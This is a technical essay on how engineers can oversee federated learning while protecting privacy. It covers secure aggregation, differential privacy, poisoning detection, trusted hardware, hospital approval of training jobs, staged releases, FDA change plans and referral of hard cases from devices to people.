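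The extra traffic is moderate. Bonawitz and colleagues calculated that 1,024 clients with about a million parameters each would send 1.73 times as much data as without protection. The number of pairs grows faster than the number of clients, from 190 pairs for 20 hospitals to about 50 million for 10,000 phones. *LightSecAgg* (2021) identifies rebuilding the masks of missing clients as the main bottleneck with many users. SecAgg+, a successor to Bonawitz's protocol, lets each client share masks with only a few others, which, according to *DisAgg* (2026), reduces the server's work from the order of $N^2$ to $N \log N$ for $N$ clients. For 20 hospitals that are nearly always online, the loss of oversight matters much more than the extra computation.

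### What a sum conceals

A reviewer who sees only the sum or average of the updates cannot tell one extreme update from several ordinary ones. If the 20 hospitals are weighted equally, an average update of 1 could mean that every hospital sent 1, or that one sent 20 and the others sent 0. The single large update might come from an attack, a software fault or a hospital with unusual patients, and the reviewer would want to know which.

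She could repeat the round without hospital C, which she suspects, and compare the two sums. Without C the sum is 8, so C's update must have been 4. This is an obvious debugging step, but *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) treats it as an attack by the operator. The paper also describes Sybil attacks, in which the operator invents all the other clients and has them send zeros, so that the sum equals the target's own contribution.

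Secure aggregation gives limited protection against an operator who controls participation. Protecting against such an operator requires making results insensitive to any one participant, which also makes it harder for an honest engineer to find the participant that caused a fault.

### Differential privacy and its budget

Differential privacy limits what such comparisons can reveal by adding random noise to each released result. Formally, a randomised procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one person's data, and for every set $S$ of possible results,

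$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

The smaller $\varepsilon$ is, the less one person's data can affect the result. Adding a patient can multiply the probability of any result by at most about 1.11 if $\varepsilon = 0.1$, and by at most about 7.4 if $\varepsilon = 2$. These figures exclude $\delta$, a very small allowance for exceptions.

The definition can also apply to a whole client instead of a person. The two are the same for a phone with one user but very different for a hospital. Protecting each patient still leaves a hospital's general practices visible, while protecting each hospital means that no result may depend much on whether that hospital took part. When one hospital has 25% of the data, protecting it would take so much noise that the results would be nearly useless. The 20 hospitals would probably have to settle for protecting patients, which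 is also better for oversight.

Suppose the engineer asks how many scans of a certain kind one hospital has marked as non-urgent, and each patient has one scan. A common method adds noise to the count from a Laplace distribution with scale $1/\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the noise has a standard deviation of about 14. This is fine if the true count is 300, but she can't distinguish a count of 10 from zero.

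She could ask the same question 20 times and average the answers, which would reduce the standard deviation to about 3, but each further query weakens the privacy guarantee. Under basic composition, the simplest way of accounting for this, the epsilons of all queries on the same data are summed, so 20 queries at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ add up to 2. If the hospitals have set a total privacy budget of 2, she has now used all of it. Eichner and colleagues therefore want a system to prove the maximum number of times an analysis can run.

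A privacy budget makes debugging awkward because engineers rarely know at the start which question to ask. An engineer with a total budget of $\varepsilon = 2$ could make a single query whose noise has a standard deviation of only 0.7, but she would use the whole budget on her first guess. Privacy losses add up only across queries about the same patients, so asking each of 20 hospitals one question about its own patients at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ uses 0.1 in total, assuming that no patient appears at two of them.

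### Synthetic examples for debugging

Even an accurate count doesn't show the engineer what a faulty image looks like. Augenstein and colleagues proposed training a generative model on the examples she would have wanted to inspect, such as those from users for whom the model's accuracy is low, and letting her look at the artificial images it generates. The generative model is trained through federated learning with differential privacy.

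They first tested the idea on a simulated keyboard, using posts from Stack Overflow, a website for programmers' questions. They introduced a bug that joined the first two words of 10% of the sentences. This raised the share of unknown words, because no vocabulary contains "i have" as a single word, but the cause could not be identified from that share alone. The researchers therefore trained a model to generate unknown words. Without the bug, the most probable ones were programming terms such as "regex" and "jsfiddle". With it, the top two were "i have" and "i am", whose spaces showed that separate words were being treated as one.

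In the second test, a hypothetical banking app reads handwriting on cheques, and an update inverts the images on half of the phones. The researchers trained one image generator on users for whom the app worked well and another on users for whom it worked badly. The generated characters were low quality, but the difference between the two sets made the inversion obvious.

The privacy results are weaker than the debugging results. The keyboard test, with 342,477 users, reached $\varepsilon = 9.22$, which allows one person's data to multiply a result's probability by about 10,000. For the images, the paper extrapolates values between 1.48 and 2.38 for an app with two million users, but the simulation itself had 3,400 users and an $\varepsilon$ of about ten million, which provides no protection.

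Both bugs were also common and easy to see. Augenstein and colleagues acknowledge that faults in a small part of the data remain difficult to find, and that the experiments needed to tune a generator use up the privacy budget. This method would probably miss the hospital that marks a kind of partly collapsed lung as non-urgent. Only the hospital's labels are wrong, not its images, so a radiologist could notice the error only if the artificial scans were sharp enough to diagnose. Generators already reproduce rare cases poorly, and differential privacy makes that worse.

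### Poisoning and why detectors need the updates

The faults described so far are accidents, but poisoning is usually deliberate. It corrupts a model through bad data or bad updates during training. An attacker who controls a client's data might label images of collapsed lungs as healthy. An attacker who controls the client's software can skip the training and send whatever numbers would shift the global model most. A backdoor is particularly hard to find because the model behaves normally unless an image contains a trigger, such as a small mark in one corner, and ordinary test images don't contain it.

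According to Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues, most early defences work at the server. Some look for outliers among the updates, and others use robust aggregation, which combines the updates in a way that limits the effect of extreme ones. Suppose hospital C sends 400 instead of 4. The mean of 3, 5 and 400 is 136, but the median is 5, so the attack barely affects an aggregator that uses the median. However, the server needs the individual updates to find the median, and with secure aggregation it has only their sum, 408.

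*SAFELearning* (2021) makes the same point about backdoors. Because secure aggregation hides the local models, an attacker can submit any parameters, and the server often has no validation data to test the result. Some methods for catching free riders (clients that take the global model without contributing data) also look for anomalies at the server.

Seeing the updates would not solve the problem entirely. Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues describe a "cat-and-mouse" dynamic in which researchers design attacks to get around existing defences, then design defences against the latest attacks. Engineers also can't infer intent from an update, because a hospital that mislabels lungs out of habit can send the same update as an attacker who does so deliberately. An engineer can use a detector to identify which hospital to call, but the detector shouldn't exclude a hospital on its own.

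### Robust aggregation that works with masks

One compromise is to apply secure aggregation to small groups of clients. The server then receives the sum of each group's updates and can compare the groups, but it still can't inspect an individual client's update.

Suppose the server divides the 20 hospitals at random into five groups of four. Nineteen hospitals send an update of 1 and one sends 41. The group averages are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 11. Their median is 1, while the mean of all the updates is 3. The engineer also knows that the odd update came from one of the four hospitals in the last group. If she regroups the hospitals at random and the same hospital sends another odd update in the next round, on average fewer than one of the other hospitals will have been in its group both times.

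This is useful to her because it weakens privacy. Each hospital's update is now hidden among three others instead of nineteen, and regrouping the hospitals narrows down the source further. In practice, the signal is also less clear because honest updates differ too. The median also fails if an attacker controls hospitals in three of the five groups.

Clipping is a simpler defence that sets a maximum size $S$ for every update $\Delta$:

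$$\Delta_{\text{clipped}} = \Delta \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{S}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}\right)$$

Clipping at a limit of 10 shrinks C's update from 400 to 10, and the average of the three hospitals' updates from 136 to 6. Differentially private training, which Augenstein and colleagues used in their experiments, already includes clipping. But the client has to clip its update before masking it, and an attacker's client can skip that step. Clients could attach a cryptographic proof that they have kept to the limit, but this takes more computation. Neither grouping nor clipping protects much against an attack made in small steps over many rounds, or against the mislabelled lung images.

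### Trusted hardware that runs only approved queries

Trusted hardware lets a program examine individual data without letting people see it. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor and its memory, designed so that even the machine's operator cannot read it. The hardware also issues a signed fingerprint of the program it is running. In the system that *PAPAYA Federated Analytics Stack* (2024) describes, a device compares this fingerprint with the one published with the source code before it sends any data.

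Inside such hardware, a program could clip the hospitals' updates or take their median and release only the result. The design by Eichner and colleagues, which Google has since developed further, works roughly like this:

1. Each device encrypts its data and attaches an access policy, a list of the processing steps it permits.
2. A key service, itself inside trusted hardware, gives the decryption key only to programs on that list.
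3. The service also keeps a record of past use, so that no upload contributes to more results than the policy allows.
4. Only the final result, with differential privacy applied, leaves the hardware.

Devices accept a policy only if it appears in a public log, where outsiders can compare it with the open source code. Google announced the technique for analytics in March 2025 in *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* (Van Overveldt and Ramage, 2025). By October, *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) had described a production system in which a language model inside the hardware turns each upload into a category or a structured summary. A developer can then learn how often a certain kind of failure occurs in transcripts that no person has read.

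This is the closest substitute for looking at the data. The policy sets the privacy protection and the number of uses, but it doesn't have to specify in advance what the program does with each upload, so engineers can change their question somewhat. They still can't look at an individual surprising example, and every released result counts toward the permitted number of uses.

However, the hardware is slow. Tandon (2026) reported in the talk *Toward Provably Private Insights into AI Use* (slides published by USENIX) that Google's production workloads ran only on ordinary processors. They used a model with 4 billion parameters and handled up to about 100,000 inputs per batch. Speed and memory were a significant obstacle to using models with more than 20 billion parameters. These systems also produce statistics about data on devices, which is easier than training. *Federated Learning in Practice*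 (2024) presents a prototype architecture for training large models.

Trusted hardware can also leak information. Someone who observes a program's running time, the parts of memory it uses or the length of its encrypted messages may be able to infer something about the data. Cheu and colleagues don't yet protect against these side channels, and they assume that the hardware manufacturer and the service provider don't collude. Eichner and colleagues also exclude physical attacks on the machines.

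Google's latest design responds to this weakness. Gascón and Raykova (2026) expect researchers to keep finding new side channels, so the design they describe in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* combines trusted hardware with a new form of secure aggregation that needs only one message from most devices. Individual data never appear unencrypted on a server, even inside the protected memory. Android's SafetyCore, a system service that supports safety features on phones, will use this design to measure how well its classifiers work.

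This is clearly better for privacy, but it makes poisoning harder to detect, because neither a program nor a person can compare individual updates when given only an encrypted total. Federations that want to catch bad updates may have to accept the weaker privacy protection of hardware alone.

Oversight also depends on the judgment of the people who approve programs, because the hardware can prove that an approved program ran but not that approving it was sensible. Eichner and colleagues note that whoever writes the access policy might make a mistake or act maliciously, and that users or auditors could detect this. Detection requires someone competent to read the policy and the code.

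### AntiVenom and signals from the device itself

AntiVenom, a method in Ottun's thesis, monitors how hard each device is working during training and flags unusual devices for human review. It does not need access to the data, the updates or the model, so it is compatible with secure aggregation.

The method records measurements such as processor and memory use over time, and an algorithm counts the points at which their pattern changes abruptly. Dividing this count by the duration of training gives a change point index, CPI. AntiVenom then calculates a threshold and a score for each device $k$:

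$$\text{threshold} = |\text{CPI}_{\text{idle}} - \text{CPI}_{\text{clean}}|, \qquad \text{DCPI}_k = |\text{CPI}_k - \text{threshold}|$$

A device is "idle" when it isn't training and "clean" when it is training on data known to be good. In an invented example, the index is 0.02 when idle and 0.08 in clean training, so the threshold is 0.06. A device that trains normally, with an index of 0.08, scores 0.02 and passes. A device with an index of 0.14 scores 0.08, which is above the threshold. Another classifier then judges whether the device is poisoned.

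Ottun tested this on ten Raspberry Pi 4Bs, small single-board computers of a kind also found in robots and drones, which trained a model to recognise types of litter. He poisoned one, four, seven or all ten of them, altering between 5% and 30% of each affected device's data by blurring images, covering parts of them, hiding information in them or changing their labels. Without poisoning, the federated model was 73.6% accurate. With 30% of the labels changed, accuracy fell to 70.1% when one device was affected and to 36.6% when all ten were.

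AntiVenom's classifiers distinguished poisoned from clean devices with 69–80% accuracy, according to the thesis's summary. In federated learning, two types of classifier averaged 76% accuracy using the DCPI alone, and 80% when they also used the CPI and the model's accuracy and loss. The DCPI gave similar results on a second image collection, of Chinese traffic signs, but that test used split learning, where clients and server each train part of the network.

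These are moderate results. If all four scenarios contributed equally to the test data, 55% of the records came from poisoned devices, so always answering "poisoned" would have been 55% accurate. In a real network, poisoned devices would be much rarer. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 devices are poisoned and AntiVenom correctly classifies about 80% of each kind. It would flag 8 poisoned devices and 198 clean ones, so a reviewer would have to investigate about 26 devices to find one real case. In a network of 20 hospitals with one poisoned, the reviewer would get about five flags and could call every flagged hospital.

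It also isn't obvious why the method works. A network of fixed size does the same number of calculations for a mislabelled image as for a correctly labelled one. Ottun's explanation is that poisoned data cause larger changes in the model and therefore heavier processing. He also found that poisoned training took longer, which might explain more of the signal. The method detected some attacks, including label changes, less consistently when other programs were running, and wrong labels are what the hospitals have most reason to worry about.

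AntiVenom has further limits, according to the thesis. It covers poisoned data but not manipulated updates, and it assumes that nobody has tampered with the monitoring. Hardware faults and scheduled background jobs can look like attacks, so it suits single-purpose devices better than smartphones. An attacker could also avoid an abrupt change by poisoning the data gradually. The baseline data may also be wrong, since a hospital whose labels have been wrong for years would supply those same labels as its "clean" data.

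AntiVenom is also in tension with trusted hardware. It depends on a device's workload revealing something about its data, which engineers try to prevent when they protect hardware against side channels.

### How much should stay hidden

The argument for strict privacy is that an exposed update can't be hidden again, and that a dishonest engineer or someone with a stolen password can use the same access as an honest engineer. Phone users have also been promised that nobody will read what they type. Augenstein and colleagues add that none of the debugging tasks they describe requires any particular user's data. Engineers need to know what is generally going wrong, and privacy-preserving tools can often show them.

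But strict privacy can also harm people. If a scanner misses a patient's collapsed lung, keeping the hospital's update secret does little for that patient. The tools that Augenstein and colleagues tested found faults that affected many users at once, but some serious faults come from a single client or affect only a small group of patients. Differential privacy obscures small groups by design, so the people it hides most, those with the rarest conditions, are also the least protected against errors.

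Strict privacy seems right for phones. An engineer who found a strange update from an anonymous phone could do little except exclude it, and software in trusted hardware can exclude it without showing it to her. The case for strict privacy is much weaker with 20 hospitals. They can sign contracts about who may look at what, and they already employ people who are allowed to see the scans, so I would be reluctant to hide their updates from everyone.

 

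They could also keep the updates masked and do the inspection at the suspected hospital. The other 19 hospitals train a version of the model without it. The suspected hospital then runs that version on its own scans and lists those where the model disagrees with the hospital's labels. The local radiologists consider their labels correct, so a radiologist from another hospital reads 200 of the listed scans on site. At one minute per scan, this takes her less than three and a half hours, and no image leaves the building. The hospitals would need a legal basis for her visit and computing time for a second training run. They would also have to restrict who can compare the two versions of the model.

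## Approving training jobs and model releases

Sending a radiologist to a suspected hospital helps to find a fault that is already in the model. The hospitals can also hold up a training job or a release before it does any harm, at four points:

- Before code runs, a hospital can refuse to let a training program use its data.
- Between rounds, someone can hold back the new global model until they have looked at it.
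- Before the federation accepts the finished model, each hospital can test it on its own patients.
- Before the model reaches devices, the manufacturer can decide which scanners get it first, or whether any do.

### Why approval between rounds rarely works

If training takes 100 rounds and someone has to approve each one, at a day per approval, the approvals add 100 days. Approving only the job and the release would add two days.

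The training itself may be quick. *Multi-center End-to-End Medical Data Mining with FL-Net* (Süwer, Klemm and colleagues, 2026) presents a platform for hospital research. In a test with 50 simulated sites, a training round took 3.55 seconds on average, so 100 rounds would take about six minutes. Real hospitals would be slower, because the simulated sites shared one server and the model was small, but a day's wait for approval per round would still take up most of the project.

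One day is also optimistic if all 20 hospitals have to agree. If each independently replies within a day 95% of the time, all 20 do so in only 36% of rounds.

The delay would achieve little. The approver would see a long list of parameters and some test scores, which go up and down even in normal training. If she let a bad round through, no patient would be harmed, because the model isn't in use yet and the engineer can return to an earlier version.

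Hospitals cannot recall a model update after sending it, so those concerned about privacy have to decide whether to take part before the first training round. The two approvals worth waiting for are therefore approval of the training job, before any data can leak, and approval of the model release, before the model can harm patients.

A few planned stops may still be useful. *Fed-BioMed* (Cremonesi, Vesin and colleagues, 2023) describes software that can save a training run and resume it later, because medical researchers often want to discuss partial results with clinicians. The X-ray federation could stop after rounds 25, 50 and 75 to look at each hospital's scores, which would add three days. The server could also pause automatically if accuracy drops sharply at any hospital.

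### How a hospital reviews submitted code

PySyft, an open-source platform from the organisation OpenMined, lets outside researchers run code on data they cannot see. OpenMined's *Part 4*, a chapter of the PySyft tutorial, goes through a review from the data owner's side:

1. A researcher submits a description of her project and the code she wants to run.
2. The owner reads the code and checks that it matches the description and his own rules for releasing data.
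3. He runs it on mock data, which has the same format as the real data.
4. He runs it on the real data.
5. He approves the request, and the researcher can collect the result.

The code in the tutorial trains a small model on breast cancer data and returns only its accuracy on the training data and on the test data. An owner who can read Python will easily see that it doesn't return patient records. Test accuracy is 58.7% on the mock data, which matches the researcher's own result, and 97.2% on the real data. The owner can therefore use the mock run to confirm that the code works, but not to predict the model's accuracy on the real data.

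The owner in this example runs the code on real data before he approves anything. His approval controls whether the researcher gets the result. It can't prevent damage that malicious code does while it runs, so he has to find such code by reading it before he runs it. PySyft warns him at each run that the code could be unsafe.

The tutorial has one owner and one dataset. *MRI-based and metabolomics-based age scores act synergetically for mortality prediction* (2024) describes a review across several institutions that used vantage6, another open-source platform. The project's developers first verified the program together. Developers at each institution then helped the data owner examine which data the program reads and which results it sends to the server. If satisfied, the owner added the program's SHA-256 digest, a fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character of the program,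 to a list of permitted programs. The owner's computer refuses any program whose digest is not listed.

A careful reviewer can find code that reads more data than it needs, sends out individual records or does something the description doesn't mention. But a training program is supposed to send out parameter updates, and she can't tell from the code how much a million parameters will reveal about any one patient.

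She also can't foresee what the other hospitals will contribute. A hospital could approve a faultless program and still receive a model that has learned another hospital's mistake about collapsed lungs. She may also miss malicious code. Cremonesi and colleagues' software also checks a fingerprint of the approved code at every run, but they concede that this is not a definitive fail-safe against malicious users.

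One body can review the code for all twenty hospitals, rather than each hospital reviewing it separately. *The FeatureCloud AI Store for Federated Learning in Biomedicine and Beyond* (2021) describes this approach. A member of the consortium behind the store checks that the program works as advertised, that its full source code is public, that it implements its privacy methods correctly and that the developer has assessed what it might leak. The certifier then builds the program from that source, so that users run exactly the version that passed. Central review saves work, and a small hospital may have nobody who could do it properly, but if the certifier is careless, every hospital is exposed.

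Some platforms let owners approve a person instead. Bitfount, a commercial platform, has a role that lets its holders run arbitrary code on a dataset, and its documentation warns that the company doesn't vet custom models. This is quick and may be fine for a colleague in the same building, but I wouldn't want 20 hospitals to rely on it for one another's staff.

### Approving a range of settings

With fingerprints, every site must approve the code again after even a trivial correction. Cremonesi and colleagues write that minor changes can cause "insufferable delays". They solve this by separating the code from its settings. Each hospital approves the code once, and researchers can then vary certain settings within limits that the hospital accepts. The hospital can also override some settings, for instance to limit a job's computing power.

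A hospital has to choose these limits carefully. In an example from *A Technical Policy Blueprint for Trustworthy Decentralized AI* (2025), a hospital permits federated averaging but forbids federated stochastic gradient descent, in which clients report back after very little local training, because the hospital considers the second method more vulnerable to attacks on its patients' privacy. However, as McMahan and colleagues define the methods, the second is federated averaging with a single local step on all of the client's data. If a researcher can freely set the amount of local training, they can turn the permitted method into the forbidden one without changing the code, and the fingerprint will still match.

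FL-Net lets hospitals decide more about each job. Hospital staff can see which patient variables and programs a project will use, and can exclude individual patients before accepting the job. By default, training can't start until three sites have accepted. The platform also records who approved what. Süwer and colleagues judged that only six of 14 existing platforms could fully trace approvals, versions and participants, though they were comparing those platforms with FL-Net, their own product.

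### Who holds a veto in practice

Software can let every hospital refuse a training job or model release, but whether a hospital can refuse in practice depends on its relations with the others. *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice* draws on interviews that three researchers at Carnegie Mellon University held between May and September 2025 with 21 people who work on such collaborations. The interviewees came from platform companies, research groups and organisations that hold data. The researchers then compared how often 12 challenges came up in the interviews and in the 200 most-cited papers on the subject.

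The papers concentrated on technical problems, such as reducing communication between clients and server. The interviewees talked more about law, trust and finding people who understood what federated learning was. The researchers conclude that the field largely studies the wrong problems. I think the comparison supports a weaker claim, because earlier research may have made communication efficient enough that practitioners don't mention it. Only 11 of the 21 interviews covered systems that were successfully in use, and the researchers acknowledge that their perspective is mostly American and focused on healthcare and finance.

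Every deployment in the study had a single trusted coordinator, usually the client that led the consortium, and contracts bound the members. One interviewee from a platform company said that each organisation's legal team has to approve, so a disagreement inside one organisation can block all the others. Another interviewee described an "inner circle" of more experienced members who lead larger networks, while the rest are happy to take part. Model updates in regulated industries also need approval, and the researchers point out that federated learning multiplies this burden across organisations.

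These accounts suggest that a hospital's veto is strongest before it signs. Afterwards, the coordinator runs the training and the inner circle has the most influence, so a small hospital that dislikes a new version may have little choice but to leave. Some interviewees wanted guarantees that the network could remove a departing member's contribution without retraining the model from scratch. Ordinary training over many rounds makes this difficult.

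The 20 hospitals' contract could give each hospital an absolute veto over the use of its own data and over the version on its own scanners. A veto over everyone's release needs more caution, because it lets one hospital deny an improvement to the other 19. FL-Net requires all participating institutions to agree before it publishes a tool based on their model to other users, which makes sense because publication could expose something about all their data. Requiring unanimity for a safety update, however, makes the current version more likely to stay in use, even if it is worse.

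### Acceptance tests at each hospital

Before accepting a model, each hospital can test it on cases kept out of training. The federation should look at each hospital's results separately. Suppose the old X-ray model found 90% of urgent cases at each of 20 hospitals, and the new one finds 93% at 19 of them and 73% at the last. The average rises to 92%, but at the last hospital the model now misses 27 of every 100 urgent patients instead of 10. Weighting the average by size can make this drop even harder to see. If the last hospital is the smallest, with 0.5% of the scans, the weighted average is 92.9%.

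The federation might therefore refuse any model that performs too badly at even one hospital. Small hospitals, however, have small test sets. In a trial at three French hospitals, Cremonesi and colleagues held back a tenth of each hospital's images for testing, but the smallest dataset had only 32 cases, which leaves about three.

The smallest hospital in the X-ray federation would do better. A tenth of its 2,000 scans is 200, and if a tenth of those are urgent, it has 20 urgent cases to test on. Suppose it rejects any model that misses four or more of them. A model that really finds 90% of urgent cases would fail this test 13% of the time by chance, and one that finds only 73% would pass 17% of the time. If all 20 hospitals had test sets this small and each could veto the release, at least one would reject a good model 94% of the time. A failed test should therefore lead to a larger one,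 with more scans from that hospital, before anyone rejects the model for good.

The tests also contain any errors in the labels, such as those of the hospital that marks a kind of partly collapsed lung as non-urgent. If the other hospitals' data taught the model to classify these lungs correctly, its score on that hospital's test would fall, and the hospital might veto an update that would have helped its patients. Outside radiologists should label at least part of each test set.

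The version already on the scanners is a better standard for judging a new model than a model trained on pooled data, since patients will get the existing version if the hospital refuses the new one. One interviewee in the cross-silo study complained that clients want federated learning to match a model trained on pooled data, even where they can't legally pool the data to make the comparison.

Good results at the 20 hospitals may also not carry over to care homes and ambulances. Süwer and colleagues trained models on public hospital data to predict which patients would be readmitted within 30 days, then tested them on 26 clinics that hadn't taken part in training. The models' average AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, was between about 0.53 and 0.60, and results varied widely between clinics. Models trained on pooled data did about as badly, so federated training wasn't the main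 problem. Still, testing only at the participating sites would have led people to expect better results.

### Releasing to a few scanners first

In a staged release, the manufacturer installs the new model on a few devices, waits, and installs it on more only if nothing goes wrong. This limits the harm from faults that the acceptance tests miss. Kairouz and colleagues mention staged release in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* as part of the usual launch process for models on phones.

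The fault described earlier misjudges one scan in 500. At 20 X-rays per scanner per day, releasing the faulty model to all 2,000 scanners would cause about 560 errors in the first week, while releasing it to 20 scanners would cause five or six. If staff notice and report one error in five, the manufacturer has a 67% chance of receiving at least one report from the smaller release that week and an 89% chance within two weeks. One report may not make anyone suspect the model, so the early sites should also have a radiologist check a sample of scans.

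The choice of scanners matters as much as the number. If all 20 are in the wards of the largest hospital, the manufacturer learns nothing about older scanners in ambulances. It would be better to include a few scanners from every setting and run both versions on some of the same images, so that people can look at the cases where the versions disagree.

Delaying a release can also cause errors. If the old model is wrong on one scan in 250 and the new one on only one in 500, keeping the old version on 1,980 scanners leads to about 550 avoidable errors a week. An urgent correction should move through the stages faster than a routine update if the manufacturer can quickly restore the previous version.

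### Authorising future updates in advance

A company that retrains its model every month would need all these approvals every month. If the model is a medical device, the company may also need the regulator's approval. In the United States, manufacturers can use a predetermined change control plan to ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorise a whole class of updates at once.

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe the planned modifications, the methods for developing, validating and implementing them, and their likely impact. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new submission for each one. The guidance also explains when a change still requires a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on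 AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

For the X-ray model, an invented plan might look like this:

| Part of the plan | Content |
|---|---|
| Modifications | Monthly retraining on new X-rays from the same 20 hospitals, with the same network and the same triage categories |
| Methods | A test at every hospital with a minimum score at each, then release in three stages |
| Impact | The risk of worse results at small hospitals or on older scanners, and how the tests would detect it |

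Extending the model to children would fall outside this plan.

The strongest reason for such plans is that the manufacturer has to choose the pass mark before it knows the result. A company that has spent months on a new version will be tempted to find a test that the version passes. Advance authorisation also makes corrections quicker and saves the regulator from reading 12 nearly identical submissions a year, which reviewers would read less carefully as the year went on.

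The argument against this approach is that the FDA judges a description of the change instead of the change itself. This is a particular problem for federated learning, because two updates with the same description can come from very different data. If a hospital adopts a faulty labelling guideline in March, the April update still fits the description "monthly retraining on new X-rays from the same 20 hospitals". Nobody at the FDA or the manufacturer has seen the new labels, so the error will be caught only if the tests in the plan happen to detect it.

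Small losses can also add up. Suppose the plan lets each version find up to one percentage point fewer urgent cases than the version before it. After 12 monthly updates, a model that started out finding 92% of urgent cases could be finding only 80%, without failing any test. Requiring every version to match the one the FDA originally reviewed would easily prevent this.

The hidden data are harder to deal with. The plan could require a person to examine the actual change whenever a hospital joins, alters its labelling guidelines or has results that move by more than three points in either direction. Routine updates would only need to pass the tests, leaving the release committee time for the unusual ones. With these conditions, I think advance authorisation is safer than monthly approval by people who can't keep up, but it would be a mistake to accept a plan that relies on a single average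 score.

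## Referring a device's decision to a person in time

A model that passes every release test will still get some cases wrong after deployment. A device can limit the harm by handing difficult cases to a person instead of deciding them itself, which researchers call deferral. Deferral helps only if the device picks the right cases and the person's answer arrives in time.

### When a case is worth referring

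The usual rule compares the expected cost of keeping a case with that of referring it. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) traces it to work by Chow in 1970. Once engineers have trained a model, it should hand over the cases on which its expected loss exceeds the expert's by more than the cost of calling the expert. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) suggests splitting the cost of a referral into a penalty that applies if the expert is wrong and a fixed fee. On a device, waiting can also do harm. With a term for delay, the device should refer case $x$ if

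$$q(x)\,L > h(x)\,L + c + d(x)$$

Here $q$ is the model's estimate of the probability that it is wrong, and $h$ is the probability that the person is wrong. $L$ is the harm an error does, $c$ is the cost of the person's time, and $d$ is the expected harm from the delay. Dividing by $L$ gives a threshold for the model's uncertainty: $q > h + (c+d)/L$.

In an invented example, a wrong triage category does 1,000 units of harm, a radiologist's time costs 10 units and the wait costs 20. The radiologist is wrong on 4% of such scans, so the threshold is 7%. A scan with an estimated 15% chance of error costs 150 units if the scanner keeps it and 70 if the scanner refers it. In an ambulance with a poor signal, the wait might cost 150 units instead of 20. The threshold then rises to 20%, and the scanner should show the model's answer for the very same scan. (A real system would also use a higher $L$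 for missing an urgent case than for a false alarm.)

The person's error rate is hard to estimate too. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) considers systems that receive the outcome of every case but get the expert's answer only when they pay for it. A scanner that rarely refers a certain kind of scan therefore gathers little evidence about whether radiologists would do better on it.

Like the entropy score in active learning, the rule fails when the model is confidently wrong, because $q$ is only the model's estimate. Suppose the model estimates a 2% chance of error on one of the mislabelled collapsed lungs, when the true chance is 90%. Keeping the scan appears to cost 20 units and referring it 70, so the scanner keeps it, at a true expected cost of 900. The scanner would keep the scan even if review were free and instant, because 2% is below the radiologist's 4% chance of error.

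Engineers can check whether the estimates are calibrated, meaning that the model is wrong on about 2% of the scans for which it estimates a 2% chance of error. But a model that is wrong on 20 of 1,000 such scans passes this check even if all 20 show the same kind of collapsed lung.

Some referrals should therefore not depend on the model's confidence. A fixed rule could refer any patient with low blood oxygen whose scan the model calls non-urgent, and the radiographer could have a button that sends any scan to a radiologist. Similarly, the driverless taxi company Waymo told US Senator Edward Markey in a letter (2026) that its cars request help in ambiguous situations even if the software could confidently proceed.

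### The time budget

A referral has to fit into the time before harm:

$$T_{\text{detect}} + T_{\text{send}} + T_{\text{queue}} + T_{\text{orient}} + T_{\text{decide}} + T_{\text{return}} \le T_{\text{harm}}$$

The device has to detect the problem and send a request, which may wait in a queue. A person then has to understand the scene and decide, and the answer has to travel back to the device. $T_{\text{harm}}$ starts when the problem becomes detectable.

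*Adaptive neuro-fuzzy risk index for safe and interpretable lane-change decisions* (2026) estimates the time available to a car approaching a hazard as the distance to the hazard minus a safety distance, divided by the car's speed. At 50 km/h, a car 100 metres from a blocked lane with a safety distance of 20 metres has 5.8 seconds. If a person would need longer than the time available, the paper's system brakes or takes other evasive action by itself.

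The network takes little of this time. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds between its cars and its US centres, and about 250 milliseconds for centres abroad. A car at 50 km/h travels 2.1 metres in 150 milliseconds and 3.5 metres in 250. If a person then takes 10 seconds to grasp the scene, the car travels another 139 metres. The table gives a full time budget that uses the US delay and invented values for all the other times.

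| Step | Time (seconds) | Distance at 50 km/h (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.5 | 6.9 |
| Message to the centre | 0.15 | 2.1 |
| Queue | 2 | 27.8 |
| Orientation | 10 | 138.9 |
| Decision | 2 | 27.8 |
| Message to the car | 0.15 | 2.1 |
| Total | 14.8 | 205.6 |

Using a US centre instead of one abroad reduces the round-trip delay by 0.2 seconds, or 2.8 metres of travel. Reducing orientation time from ten seconds to nine shortens the distance by 13.9 metres.

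Public debate has nevertheless focused on network delay. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, lists worst-case delays of 500 milliseconds at May Mobility and 333 at Zoox. Motional's messages take 300 milliseconds from the car to the centre and 80 back, while Aurora and Tesla gave no figures. The report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and notes that no research or federal standard has set a limit on delay for remote advice.

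A limit would be useful, but the total time from request to answer matters far more for a car that drives itself while it waits. According to Waymo's letter, the average total is "a matter of seconds". That average covers tasks from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle, so it is a poor guide to how long the hardest requests take. Regulators should ask for the times of the slowest 1%.

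A device can also take so long to detect a problem that no time is left to refer the decision to a person. Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues (2021), in *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators*, describe the 2018 crash of an Uber test car in Arizona. The system took six seconds to recognise a pedestrian pushing a bicycle. It determined that the car had to brake hard only 1.3 seconds before the collision, too late for any remote operator to help.

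### How long people need to understand a scene

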